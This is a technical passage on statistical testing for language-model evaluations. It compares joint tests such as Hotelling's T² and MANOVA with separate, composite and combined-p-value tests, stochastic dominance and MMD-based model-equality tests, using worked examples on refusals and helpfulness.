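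Nearly redundant metrics cause more trouble because the test still runs. Suppose two judges score refusals, their errors correlate at 0.99, and the change is $z = 1.0$ according to one judge and 1.5 according to the other. Neither result is significant on its own, but T² is 14.1, with a p-value of 0.0009. The judges almost always agree, so even a small gap between them is surprising. One judge could be reacting slightly differently to the new model's style. In that case, the joint test has found a real difference, but not the change in refusals that the evaluator was looking for.

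### The ellipse and the rectangle

The difference between joint and separate testing is easiest to see on a plot with the $z$ for refusals on the horizontal axis and the $z$ for helpfulness on the vertical axis. Each comparison of two models is a point, and a comparison with no difference on either metric lies at the origin.

Two separate tests with a Bonferroni correction define a rectangle around the centre, here a square with edges at −2.24 and +2.24. Any point outside it has at least one significant metric. The square's shape does not depend on the correlation.

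The boundary of the joint test is an ellipse. When refusals and helpfulness have a sampling correlation of −0.8, chance results form a long, narrow cloud from the upper left to the lower right, because samples that overstate refusals also tend to understate helpfulness. The ellipse follows this cloud, reaching 3.28 from the centre along its long axis but only 1.09 along its short one. A movement of a given length therefore counts for more across the cloud than along it. Statisticians call distance measured this way the Mahalanobis distance, and T² is its square, scaled by the sample size.

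The ellipse is the smallest region that contains 95% of the chance results. Its area is 56% of the square's, and the square includes two large corners where chance results almost never fall. A point in one of those corners is strong evidence of a change, but the separate tests cannot detect it. The ends of the ellipse, however, extend beyond the other two corners of the square, and there the separate tests detect changes that the joint test misses.

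### The two cases

Case A lies near one end of the ellipse. Refusals rise with a $z$ of +2.3 and helpfulness falls with a $z$ of −2.3, so

$$T^2 = \frac{5.29 - 8.46 + 5.29}{0.36} = 5.88,$$

which is just below 5.99. The p-value is 0.053. The joint test finds no significant change, although both separate tests were significant even after a Bonferroni correction.

This is known as Rao's paradox, after the statistician C. R. Rao. It occurs here because the errors in the two metrics are so strongly correlated that the second result adds little to the first. If refusals and helpfulness were uncorrelated, the same two values would give a T² of 10.6 and a p-value of 0.005. In case A, the weighted sum with the largest $z$ is the standardised rise in refusals plus the standardised fall in helpfulness. Its $z$ is 2.42, barely above the 2.3 of each metric alone and below the 2.45 that the joint test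 requires to account for every possible weighted sum.

*Post-hoc paradoxes* (2025), a note from the University of Geneva, argues that such disagreements are not real paradoxes, because statistical theory predicts exactly when they will happen. It argues that the difficulty is in interpreting and reporting them. But many researchers run separate tests only after a significant joint test. In case A, an evaluator who followed that rule would report nothing, even though the new model refuses more and helps less.

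Case B lies across the short axis. Refusals and helpfulness both rise with a $z$ of +1.2, so

$$T^2 = \frac{1.44 + 2.30 + 1.44}{0.36} = 14.4,$$

with a p-value of 0.0007. Neither separate test came close to significance. By chance alone, more refusals should come with less help. When both go up, the sum of the two $z$ values is 2.4, and the standard deviation of that sum is only 0.63, because errors in one metric mostly cancel errors in the other.

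| | T² | Joint p-value | Each separate p-value | Smallest Holm-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 5.88 | 0.053 | 0.021 | 0.043 |
| Case B | 14.4 | 0.0007 | 0.23 | 0.46 |

The joint and separate results differ only slightly in case A, where the p-values lie just on either side of 0.05 and values of 2.33 instead of 2.3 would have made the joint test significant too. They differ far more in case B. With two metrics, then, the joint test is slightly less sensitive than separate tests to deviations that follow the usual pattern, but much more sensitive to deviations that go against it.

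Case B, however, is significant only because the errors are correlated. With uncorrelated errors, T² would be 2.9 and the p-value 0.24. The result is significant only if the correlation is more negative than about −0.52. An evaluator who reports such a result should also report the estimated correlation, because readers cannot check its significance from the two separate results alone.

A significant T² also doesn't show the direction of a change. In case B it is evidence that the pair of averages has moved. The separate estimates suggest that refusals and helpfulness both rose, though both estimates are uncertain. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the evaluator minds the extra refusals.

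### Metrics from separate prompt sets

For two fixed models, metrics from independent prompt sets have a sampling correlation of zero. No prompt has a score on both metrics, so there are no complete rows from which to compute $S$. The evaluator can add the squared values instead,

$$T^2 \approx z_1^2 + z_2^2,$$

and still use the cut-off of 5.99. The two prompt sets can have different sizes. The ellipse becomes a circle with a radius of 2.45, and the joint test no longer has any unusual combination to exploit, since every combination of signs is equally likely by chance.

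The two approaches can still disagree. If both metrics have a $z$ of 1.8, T² is 6.48 and the p-value is 0.039, so the joint test is significant. Each separate p-value is 0.072, above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.025. If one metric has a $z$ of 2.3 and the other has a $z$ of 0, the first metric's separate p-value of 0.021 is significant, but T² is 5.29 and the joint p-value is 0.071.

The joint test's remaining advantage is that it pools evidence across metrics, which helps when several metrics change moderately but hurts when only one does. T² also doesn't distinguish improvement from deterioration. A model with less over-refusal and less harmful compliance gets the same T² as one with more of both, if the changes are the same size.

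### The cost of adding metrics

Adding a metric to a joint test raises the cut-off, whether or not that metric changes. The 5% cut-off is 3.84 for one metric, 5.99 for two, 11.1 for five and 18.3 for ten. A metric that does not change and is uncorrelated with the others adds only noise to T².

If one of ten independent metrics has changed, with an expected $z$ of 3.5, the joint test detects the change about two times in three, while a separate test with a Bonferroni correction detects it three times in four. If all ten have changed, each with an expected $z$ of 1.2, the joint test detects this about three times in four, while at least one Bonferroni-corrected test does so only 43% of the time.

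The next table gives the expected $z$ needed for an 80% chance of detection when the metrics are independent and the sample is large. When every metric changes, a change counts as detected in the Bonferroni figures if at least one test is significant.

| Number of metrics | One changes: joint test | One changes: Bonferroni | All change equally: joint test | All change equally: Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
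| 2 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The required number of prompts grows with the square of these values. With ten metrics, the joint test needs about 22% more prompts than Bonferroni to detect a change in one metric, but Bonferroni needs nearly twice as many prompts as the joint test to detect equal changes in all ten. Joint testing therefore suits an evaluator who expects a change spread across many metrics better than one who expects a specific regression.

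A test designed for the direction in which the metrics actually change would have more power than either. If all ten metrics changed by 1.2 and the evaluator had decided in advance to test their plain average, the power would be 97%. But the same test would miss a change that raised five metrics and lowered the other five by the same amount, because the average change would be zero.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2021) note in *BONuS* that in most problems with several metrics, no single test is the most powerful against every possible change. They call the power lost by not knowing where the effects lie the "price of agnosticism". Their opening simulation has 10,000 null hypotheses, each about ten quantities, and 500 are false. All the real effects lie along one line in the ten-dimensional space. A test restricted to this line clearly outperforms the standard joint test, which spreads its power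 over all ten dimensions.

An evaluator doesn't normally know that line, but BONuS can estimate it when there are many hypotheses to learn from. The method mixes the real results with artificial ones that contain no effect, hides which are which, and looks for a common pattern in the mixture. It then uses the artificial results to estimate how many false claims to expect, which controls the false discovery rate even if the estimated pattern is wrong.

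Li and colleagues applied the method to 128 language models, using about 1.67 million comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. For each model, they tested the joint null hypothesis that none of five languages (German, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Italian) affected its performance. At every false discovery rate they tried, their method found language effects in more models than the standard joint test did. They do not know the true effects, so they can treat the extra findings as evidence of greater power only because the method is guaranteed to limit false ones.

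This remedy needs many similar comparisons. A developer with results from hundreds of earlier updates could learn which combinations of metrics tend to move together and aim the next test at those combinations. Someone who compares two models only once has to choose the direction from prior knowledge or accept the lower power of an untargeted test.

### When the metrics are highly correlated

The table above assumes independent metrics. Correlation changes which effects a joint test finds easily, and the results can be surprising. Bubeliny (2010), in *Hotelling's test for highly correlated data*, worked them out for sets of genes, whose activity levels often rise and fall together. The derivation assumes that every pair of the $m$ variables has the same positive correlation $\rho$ and that $k$ of them shift by one standard deviation while the rest stay put. Apart from a factor for the sample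 size, the expected strength of the evidence in T² is then

$$\frac{k\,[1+(m-k-1)\rho]}{(1-\rho)\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}.$$

With ten variables, the formula gives these values:

| Variables that shift | Uncorrelated | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 1 | 4.5 |
| 5 of 10 | 5 | 12.8 |
| 10 of 10 | 10 | 1.2 |

When the variables are uncorrelated, a change is easier to detect the more variables it shifts. At a correlation of 0.8, a shift in half of the ten variables is the easiest to detect, and an equal shift in all ten is harder to detect than a shift in one. Bubeliny shows that a shift in one variable is easier to detect than a shift in every variable whenever the correlation exceeds 0.5. Random variation tends to move correlated variables together, so a uniform shift looks like chance, whereas a shift in only half of them does not.

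The result for a single shift means that an unchanged metric can help the joint test if it correlates with one that changed. Suppose helpfulness falls with a $z$ of −1.5, refusals do not change, and the correlation is −0.8. T² is then 2.25/0.36, or 6.25, which is significant. If the fall in helpfulness came from an unlucky sample of prompts, refusals should have risen. They did not, so bad luck is a less likely explanation.

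When two variables have a correlation of 0.9, a one-unit shift in just one of them is as easy to detect as a shift of 2.24 units in both in the same direction, or 0.51 units in both in opposite directions. Bubeliny checked the theory with simulated data sets of 10, 15 and 25 variables. The simulated T² values followed the shape of the predicted curves but were too high in small samples.

However, the paper's general statement that the test's power increases with the correlation is wrong. For an equal shift in all the variables, the formula reduces to $m/[1+(m-1)\rho]$, which falls as the correlation rises, from 10 to 1.2 in the example with ten variables.

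This is the exception evaluators should worry about. Suppose an update makes a model slightly worse on ten related quality metrics, where higher scores are better. If every pair of metrics has a sampling correlation of 0.8 and each metric falls with a $z$ of −3.5, each separate p-value is about 0.0005 and all ten changes pass a Bonferroni correction. But T² is only 14.9, below the cut-off of 18.3, and the joint p-value is 0.13. Case A was a narrow miss, but here, because of Rao's paradox, the joint test fails to detect a broad regression for which the separate evidence is very strong.

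### Testing a few metrics instead of all of them

One response is to leave most of the metrics out. Perlman (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Parsimonious Variable Selection for Hotelling's $T^2$-test*, studied this approach after advising a web designer who had recorded about 20 physiological variables, such as heart rate and blood pressure, for about 100 people. The overall T² showed that people reacted differently to a new page design. But this result came from a weighted sum of all the variables, and the designer wanted a difference in one or two variables that he could interpret.

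The full test, T², is the most powerful whatever the true change, but only among tests whose results stay the same under any linear transformation of the variables. Such tests give no variable special treatment. The web designer did not want a test like that, and neither does an evaluator who cares more about harmful compliance than about answer length.

Perlman therefore calculated how much power is lost by testing only one or two variables, and found cases in which none is lost. The simplest case has two variables and three subjects. If the true effect is large, only one variable shifts, and the significance level is 5%, a t test on that variable alone is more powerful than the joint test for any correlation between −0.987 and +0.987.

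This result overstates the small test's advantage for two reasons. The comparison assumes that somebody knows in advance which variable to test, so the t test needs no correction for choosing it. And with only three subjects, the joint test has to estimate a covariance matrix from almost no data. When the sample is large and the t test has 80% power, the joint test is more powerful once the correlation is stronger than about 0.43 in either direction. Perlman calls the evidence "fragmentary and incomplete" and asks for a fuller study. For an evaluator with hundreds of prompts, the better reason to test few metrics is that the result is easier to interpret, which was the web designer's reason.

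### Evidence from classification algorithms

The advocates' main empirical evidence in machine learning comes from Yıldız and Alpaydın, who compared seven classification algorithms on four bioinformatics data sets. They used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests each algorithm on each part after training it on the other nine. This gave ten paired differences for each pair of algorithms. The 21 pairs, four data sets and ten repetitions made 840 comparisons in total.

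The first experiment used an ordinary t test on the error rate and a joint test on two metrics, the true positive rate (the share of positive cases that the algorithm identifies) and the false positive rate (the share of negative cases that it wrongly flags). The second experiment compared a t test on the F measure with a joint test on the two metrics it combines, precision (the share of flagged cases that are truly positive) and recall (another name for the true positive rate).

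| Share of 840 comparisons | Error rate against true and false positive rates | F measure against precision and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests reject | 75.93% | 66.78% |
| Only the joint test rejects | 14.75% | 24.07% |
| Only the single-score test rejects | 1.52% | 1.69% |
| Neither test rejects | 7.80% | 7.46% |

On a data set about DNA splice sites, a quadratic discriminant classifier missed more true cases than a support vector machine, which raised more false alarms. Their total error rates were similar, so the t test found no difference between them, but the joint test found a clear one. The same could happen with two language models that give the wrong response equally often, one by refusing benign requests and the other by answering harmful ones.

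These figures are good evidence against merging metrics before testing them, but they do not show that joint tests are better than separate ones. Both experiments compared the joint test with a test on a single merged score. Yıldız and Alpaydın did not count how often separate tests on the two original metrics, corrected for multiple testing, would have found the same differences. Separate tests might well have found them in the splice-site example, where the algorithms differed in both kinds of error.

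Nobody knew which algorithms truly differed, so when only the joint test rejects, the difference may be real or a false positive. Real differences are likely in most cases, since seven quite different algorithms will seldom perform identically, but the experiment cannot measure the false-positive rate. The 840 comparisons are also far from independent, because they are 84 comparisons repeated ten times on the same data, and the training sets within each cross-validation overlap heavily.

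Even when the joint test correctly finds a difference, the t test on the error rate may also be right to find none. If both kinds of error are equally bad, two algorithms with equal error rates are equally good, and "no difference" is the correct answer. Yıldız and Alpaydın accept that testing the error rate is enough for someone who cares only about the total number of mistakes.

### Three or more models

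Multivariate analysis of variance, or MANOVA, extends the joint test to three or more models. The null hypothesis is that all the models have the same average on every metric. MANOVA computes two matrices. One, $H$, measures how far the models' averages lie from the overall average, and the other, $E$, measures the variation that remains within the models. A common test statistic is Wilks' lambda,

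$$\Lambda = \frac{|E|}{|E+H|},$$

where the vertical bars denote the determinant, a single number that reflects the overall spread in a matrix. Lambda is 1 when all the models have identical averages and approaches 0 as they move apart.

With two models and paired data, lambda equals $1/[1+T^2/(n-1)]$, so the two tests always agree. In Case B, which has 400 prompts, lambda is 0.965 even though the p-value is 0.0007. Lambda is this close to 1 because it measures the difference between models relative to the variation between individual prompts, which is much larger than the error of an average.

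Yıldız and Alpaydın compared five algorithms with MANOVA and, after a significant result, ran joint tests on each pair. These tests found significant differences in true and false positive rates for every pair except the linear discriminant classifier and the random forest. They point out that running several pairwise tests requires a correction for multiple comparisons. MANOVA can therefore show that some models differ on some metrics, but the evaluator still has to find out which models and which metrics.

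Their version of $E$ also includes the variation between test folds. In a language-model evaluation, the equivalent would be to ignore that all the models answered the same prompts. Mandujano Reyes shows how much this can matter for a single metric, using the six small models and 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions described earlier. An omnibus test gave an F statistic of 4.45 (p = 0.0005) when it accounted for the shared questions and 2.90 (p = 0.013) when it ignored them. A joint test on several metrics should also account for shared prompts, by subtracting each prompt's average before computing $E$.

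### What the relabelling keeps together

An evaluator can also compute the p-value for a joint test by relabelling, as in the max-T test. Whether the result is significant can then depend on what the evaluator relabels as a unit.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) tested paired differences on six metrics for 13 language models, with three replicates per model. Its joint statistic is the sum of the squares of all 78 average differences. Unlike T², it does not divide by the covariance, so it gives no extra weight to combinations of changes that go against the usual pattern. The total of 2,444 squared percentage points corresponds to a typical difference of 5.6 points.

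The analysis randomly reversed the signs of the differences to estimate how large a total chance would produce. It always flipped the six metrics of one replicate together to preserve their correlation. When it flipped each of the 39 combinations of model and replicate independently, the p-value was below 0.0001. None of the 78 separate differences was significant after a Holm correction across the models within each metric. Advocates of joint tests describe this pattern, in which there is strong evidence that something changed but no single metric to attribute it to.

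Flipping each model independently assumes that the models' errors in the same replicate are unrelated. When a second analysis dropped this assumption and flipped all 13 models in a replicate together, the p-value rose to 0.25. The paper concludes that the joint evidence depends on whether models are relabelled individually or by replicate.

But the second analysis could not have given a p-value below 0.25. Three replicates allow only eight ways to assign the signs, and reversing all the signs at once leaves every square unchanged. At least two of the eight assignments therefore always match the observed total, so the p-value is at least 2/8. If the models share errors within a replicate, three replicates are too few to establish a change, however many metrics the joint test combines, so the result is not evidence against one.

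## Combining metrics into one score or one p-value

A developer deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know whether it got worse, but T² does not distinguish improvement from deterioration. If the evaluator merges the metrics into one score before testing, a single one-sided test is enough. Ristl (2019) notes in *Methods for the analysis of multiple endpoints in small populations* that combining several outcomes can increase power, which is especially useful in trials with few patients. An evaluator with a small set of expensive prompts is in a similar position.

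### Adding up standardised metrics

The simplest merger gives every metric the same weight. The evaluator codes all metrics in the same direction, for example so that higher is worse, and divides each metric's paired differences by their standard deviation. Adding these up for each prompt gives one number per prompt, and an ordinary paired t test on those numbers does the rest. In large samples the result is

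$$z_{\text{sum}} = \frac{\sum_j z_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j \sum_k \rho_{jk}}},$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the sampling correlation between metrics $j$ and $k$, and each metric's correlation with itself counts as 1. O'Brien studied this test for clinical trials in *Procedures for comparing samples with multiple endpoints* (1984), aiming for power when one treatment is better on every outcome.

In the running example, the evaluator replaces helpfulness with lost helpfulness, which turns the correlation of −0.8 into +0.8. Both metrics in case A then have a $z$ of +2.3, so

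$$z_{\text{sum}} = \frac{2.3 + 2.3}{\sqrt{1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.8}} = \frac{4.6}{\sqrt{3.6}} = 2.42,$$

with a p-value of 0.015. The merged score detects the change that T² narrowly missed. T² had arrived at this same sum by searching for the best weights, so it needed a $z$ of 2.45, but an evaluator who fixes equal weights beforehand needs only 1.96.

In case B, lost helpfulness has a $z$ of −1.2 and refusals have a $z$ of +1.2, so the sum is zero and its p-value is 1. T² was highly significant for the same case.

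The sum works best when many metrics get slightly worse together. In the earlier example of ten correlated quality metrics whose broad decline T² missed, the equal-weight sum has a $z$ of 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.0001. But if the ten metrics are uncorrelated and only harmful compliance has worsened, a $z$ of 3.5 on that metric becomes 1.1 in the sum, because the other nine add only noise.

Simulations show the same weakness. Logan and Tamhane, in *On O'Brien's OLS and GLS Tests for Multiple Endpoints*, gave simulated patients an effect of 0.4 standard deviations on one or more of four outcomes. With uncorrelated outcomes, the equal-weight test had 99% power when all four shifted and 26% when only one did. At a correlation of 0.5, power fell to 81% and 15%, respectively.

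In *Efficiency of multivariate tests in trials in progressive supranuclear palsy*, Yousefi, Gewily and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion for a ten-item scale that measures the severity of a brain disease. They simulated 10,000 trials per scenario, with 70 patients in each group. The plain sum of the items had the highest power when the treatment improved every item equally, and corrected separate tests had the highest power when it improved only some. In the scenarios where the treatment improved only one item, the effect was 2.5 points on items that mostly run from 0 to 4. These scenarios therefore show that a sum can miss even an obvious change, but they provide little evidence about moderate ones.

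### O'Brien's covariance weights

Equal weights count overlapping metrics more than once. If two judges score refusals and a third metric measures lost helpfulness, refusals get two thirds of the weight. O'Brien's second test, known as generalised least squares or GLS, takes its weights from the correlation matrix $R$ instead:

$$\mathbf w = R^{-1}\mathbf 1, \qquad z_{\text{GLS}} = \frac{\mathbf w'\mathbf z}{\sqrt{\mathbf w'R\,\mathbf w}},$$

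where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones and $\mathbf z$ is the list of standardised differences. If the two refusal judges correlate at 0.9 and neither correlates with lost helpfulness, the weights are 0.53, 0.53 and 1, so the two judges together count about as much as lost helpfulness. With only two metrics the weights are always equal, and GLS gives the same results as the plain sum in cases A and B.

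These are the best weights if every metric has really shifted by the same number of standard deviations, but some of them can be negative. Suppose a score for overall badness correlates at 0.8 with both refusals and lost helpfulness, which correlate at 0.4 with each other. The weights are then +1.67 for refusals, +1.67 for lost helpfulness and −1.67 for overall badness. If the three metrics worsen with $z$ values of 0.5, 0.5 and 3, $z_{\text{GLS}}$ is −2.6, and the evaluator would report a significant improvement in a model that did worse on all three. Montgomery and Mahnken (2020) warn of this kind of error in *A prediction‐based test for multiple endpoints*.

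Yousefi and colleagues also found a negative weight in real data, for one item in a clinical trial they reanalysed. After they dropped that item, other items got negative weights in some of their simulated data sets. GLS also produced too many false positives in their simulations. Logan and Tamhane prefer equal weights for these reasons, and because GLS uses estimated correlations and so needs a larger sample before its large-sample approximation holds.

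O'Brien recommended another version, based on ranks instead of raw scores, for general use. It had relatively good power and accurate error rates in all his simulations.

### How much refusal is a point of helpfulness worth?

Standardising the metrics determines how much a change in one counts against a change in another, even though it looks neutral. In the running example, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.87 points for helpfulness and 35 percentage points for refusals, so equal weights treat one point of helpfulness as equivalent to about 40 percentage points of refusals. In case B, the model gains 0.05 of a point in helpfulness and refuses 2 percentage points more often, so the two changes cancel and the combined score is zero.

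Nobody chose that rate, and it can change with the choice of prompts. If the evaluator switched to less borderline prompts and the spread of the refusal differences halved, a point of helpfulness would be worth only 20 percentage points. The score would then penalize refusals twice as heavily, even though the evaluator's values hadn't changed.

It is better to choose the weights openly, before seeing the results, and to report what happens under other reasonable choices. For cases A and B, the standardised metrics give these results:

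| Weight on lost helpfulness and on refusals | Case A, $z$ | Case B, $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2.41 | −0.42 |
| 1 and 1 | 2.42 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.41 | +0.42 |
| 0 and 1 | 2.30 | +1.20 |

Case A is significant whatever the weights, so a disagreement about values would not change the result. In case B, the weights determine whether the new model looks slightly better or slightly worse, but no pair of positive weights gives a $z$ beyond 1.2 in either direction. The combination that makes T² significant subtracts one metric from the other, so it counts lost helpfulness as a benefit. A developer is unlikely to choose such a score, but it does show that the model's behaviour has changed.

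Cancellation is more dangerous when one metric measures harm. If an update makes a model more permissive, so that over-refusal falls ($z = -3$) and harmful compliance rises ($z = +3$), an equal-weight score is zero. A developer who would not accept more harmful answers in exchange for fewer refusals should leave harmful compliance out of the composite and give it its own non-inferiority test.

### Combining p-values

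Sometimes the evaluator cannot add up scores, because the metrics come from different prompts or only the p-values are available. Fisher's method combines $m$ p-values into

$$X = -2\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ln p_j ,$$

which follows a chi-square distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. It suits two fixed models with separate prompt sets. Two metrics that each have a $z$ of 1.8 and a p-value of 0.072 give a combined p-value of 0.032.

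When the metrics share prompts, Fisher's method counts the same evidence repeatedly. In the extreme case where all the metrics are identical, a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of 9.3% with two metrics and 21% with ten. In case A, the method gives a p-value of 0.004, much smaller than the 0.015 from the sum, which accounts for the correlation. In case B, it gives 0.21 because, like the separate tests, it ignores the correlation.

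The harmonic mean p-value tolerates dependence much better. With equal weights it is

$$\bar p = \frac{m}{\sum_j 1/p_j}.$$

The harmonic mean of identical p-values is that same p-value, so a duplicated metric adds no false evidence. Small p-values dominate the harmonic mean. For example, one p-value of 0.001 and nine of 0.5 give 0.0098, almost the same as a Bonferroni correction. Several moderate p-values do little to lower the result. The two p-values of 0.072 that Fisher's method combined into 0.032 have a harmonic mean of 0.072. The raw harmonic mean tends to be slightly too small to serve as a p-value, so the method adjusts it.

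Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *DHP Benchmark*, tested whether language models can judge text quality. They damaged good texts in known ways and checked whether a model's scores dropped on metrics such as fluency and relevance. Because the metrics were correlated, they combined the p-values using the harmonic mean. A small combined p-value showed that the model had detected some damage. But the model could have lowered a text's relevance score when the damage was to fluency, and this mistake would hardly affect the harmonic mean. They therefore added weights based on ten experts' votes about which metrics each kind of damage should affect.

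Their printed formula for the unweighted version has a 1 in the numerator where the number of metrics should be. Applied literally, it would turn four p-values of 0.2 into a combined value of 0.05.

Two-sided p-values also don't show the direction of a change. If a model gets significantly better on one metric and significantly worse on another, both Fisher's method and the harmonic mean give strong evidence of a change, much as T² does. An evaluator who wants evidence that the model got worse has to combine one-sided p-values.

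### Merging across metrics and data sets

*Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues, 2025) describes an IBM software framework that can combine either metrics or p-values. When several metrics score the same items, the framework standardises the metrics, reverses the sign of any where lower is better, and averages them for each item. When the data sets contain different items, it tests each data set separately and combines the p-values with the harmonic mean.

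The framework never estimates the correlation between metrics. Within a data set, this does not raise the error rate, because the spread of the per-item averages already reflects that correlation. It does affect the weighting, because overlapping metrics count more than once. Across data sets, the framework relies on the harmonic mean p-value, which tolerates dependence. If the two systems are fixed and the items are drawn independently, Fisher's method would also be valid and often more powerful.

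Ackerman and colleagues applied the framework to results for 15 code models from CrossCodeEval, a benchmark of code completion in C#, Java, Python and TypeScript, with three metrics for each language. All 105 pairs of models differed significantly. However, the framework uses two-sided tests when it compares all pairs, so a pair can count as different because one model is better at C# and the other at Java. The framework also reports an average effect size, which keeps the direction of the difference.

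It corrects for the number of pairs with Holm–Šidák, a variant of Holm's procedure with slightly looser thresholds. Ackerman and colleagues state that this controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence. That is true of Holm's original thresholds, but the looser ones need independence or certain kinds of dependence. The practical difference is tiny. For ten tests, the first threshold is 0.0051 instead of 0.0050.

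In these data, the ranking barely depended on the method. A plain average of all the scores put the same six models on top, in a slightly different order. But Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how different weights would change the results, and the effect of weights is the main doubt about any composite score.

### Ranking models without fixed weights

Stochastic dominance is a way to compare models without choosing a single set of weights. For one metric where higher is better, model A first-order dominates model B if, for every threshold, the share of answers scoring at or below it is no larger for A than for B. Anyone who prefers higher scores should then like A at least as much as B, however much they value each step on the scale.

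Second-order dominance compares the averages of the worst 1% of answers, the worst 2%, and so on up to all of them. Suppose A always scores 3, and B scores 1 half the time and 5 the other half. Neither dominates in the first order. A dominates in the second because its average is the same and its worst answers are better, so everyone who dislikes risk should prefer A.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues applied these ideas to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (2024), using eight automatic metrics on about 5,000 samples. They converted each answer's scores to percentiles and combined these into a "metrics portfolio" using a weighted geometric mean. With two equally weighted metrics, an answer at the 10th percentile on one and the 90th on the other gets 0.30, below the ordinary average of 0.50, so a good score only partly makes up for a bad one. They then tested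 the portfolios for dominance. Flan-T5, an older Google model, came close to last in these rankings but sixth by average win rate, a common leaderboard measure that doesn't account for how bad the bad answers are.

The user still has to choose a weight for each metric in the portfolio, and the portfolio's formula treats the metrics as independent. Dominance here protects against rare bad answers but does not show which weights are right.

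*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) compares systems without weighting the metrics. It uses a method that Jansen and colleagues developed in 2024 for choosing classifiers. One system dominates another only if its average score is at least as high under every scoring rule compatible with the metrics. A compatible rule never gives a higher score to an answer that is worse on every metric, and it reflects the size of differences where size is meaningful, as it is for automatic metrics but not for human ratings. If each system has the higher average under some compatible rule, the two are incomparable. The systems that no other system strictly dominates form the GSD-front.

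On the observed averages, the two models in case B are incomparable, because the old model does better on refusals and the new one does better on helpfulness. Calling them incomparable seems more accurate than reporting the composite score of zero, which suggests that they are equally good.

Garces Arias and colleagues used the method to ask whether any of five decoding strategies, which are ways of choosing a model's next word, had made human writing redundant. They collected six continuations of each of 50 prompts from WikiText and Wikinews, one by a human and one by Qwen 2.5-7B under each strategy. Two of the researchers rated the 300 texts from 1 to 5 without knowing their source, and the third metric was an automatic score called Q*Text.

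The null hypothesis was that human text lies outside the front. Rejecting it required a significant result in a separate test against each of the five strategies, and all five results were significant at the 5% level. However, the overall result remains significant only if at most one of the 50 prompts comes from a different distribution than the rest, which is a strict condition for prompts from two sources.

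The conclusion is also modest, because a place on the front means only that no strategy beats human text under every compatible rule. Adding metrics makes a place on the front easier to get, since a system needs an advantage under just one rule. With ten metrics, most models might be incomparable. The study also didn't avoid weighting entirely, because Q*Text combines coherence, diversity and perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is), and someone had already decided how to weigh them against one another.

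## Comparing whole output distributions instead of chosen metrics

Every method so far starts from a list of metrics, so it cannot detect a change that none of those metrics measures. For example, an update could lead a model to flatter its users without changing its refusal rate or helpfulness score.

Averages can also hide a change in a behaviour that is being measured. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) compare a normal and a Poisson distribution of scores, both with an average and standard deviation of 1. If scores below zero are unsafe, about 16% of answers are unsafe under the normal distribution and none are under the Poisson.

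The alternative is to test whether the two models' outputs come from the same distribution. This is especially useful to customers who use a model through a provider's API. They cannot see whether the provider has switched to a cheaper version, and they do not know which behaviour would get worse if it had.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

If two models are the same, answers from one should be as similar to the other's answers as they are to each other. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far two models depart from this. It is computed with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two texts are. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a simple kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or part of a word).

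Suppose the old model answers a prompt with "Yes, you can" and "Yes, you may", and the new model answers with "No, you cannot" and "No, you shouldn't". Counting each word as a token, the old model's answers match in two positions out of three, and so do the new model's. An old answer and a new one match only in "you", one position out of three. With $\bar k$ for average similarity,

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \bar k_{\text{old,old}} + \bar k_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{old,new}} = \tfrac23 + \tfrac23 - \tfrac23 = \tfrac23 .$$

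The result would be close to zero for identical models. With many prompts, the evaluator compares only answers to the same prompt and averages the results.

The evaluator can estimate how large the MMD would be by chance alone by drawing two fresh samples from the old model, computing their MMD and repeating this many times. Shuffling the existing answers between the two samples, as in the relabelling for the max-T test, takes less compute because it requires no new answers. The p-value is the share of these simulated MMDs that are at least as large as the observed one.

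The kernel determines which differences the MMD measures. If it gives two answers a similarity of 1 when both are refusals and 0 otherwise, the MMD for a prompt is the squared difference between the two models' refusal rates on it. This per-prompt test can detect a change in which prompts a model refuses, even if its overall refusal rate stays the same. If the kernel multiplies two answers' scores on each metric and adds up the products, the MMD is the sum of the squared differences in average scores. Hotelling's T² starts from the same differences but also accounts for their covariance.

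Some kernels can detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data. One assigns identical texts a similarity of 1 and all others 0, but small samples of long answers may contain no identical texts. The position-matching kernel works better with small samples because it counts partial matches. However, it only compares how often each token appears at each position. If one model writes "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, and another model does the same with "red bus" and "blue car", their MMD under this kernel is zero. The test therefore can't detect differences in how tokens combine, much as separate tests can't detect differences in how metrics combine.

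### Tests on known changes and commercial services

Gao and colleagues first tried the method on changes they had made themselves. They asked five open models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages, with an average of 10 continuations per passage, each up to 50 tokens long. They compared the original models with watermarked versions, whose outputs carry a hidden statistical pattern, and with quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. At the 5% significance level, the test's median power was 77.4%, but its power was much lower for the mildest change, from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

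The test also detected further training. After only 42 training steps on computer code, it detected a change in Llama-3 8B's continuations of Wikipedia passages more than half the time. When one model replaced another, power was 100% except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

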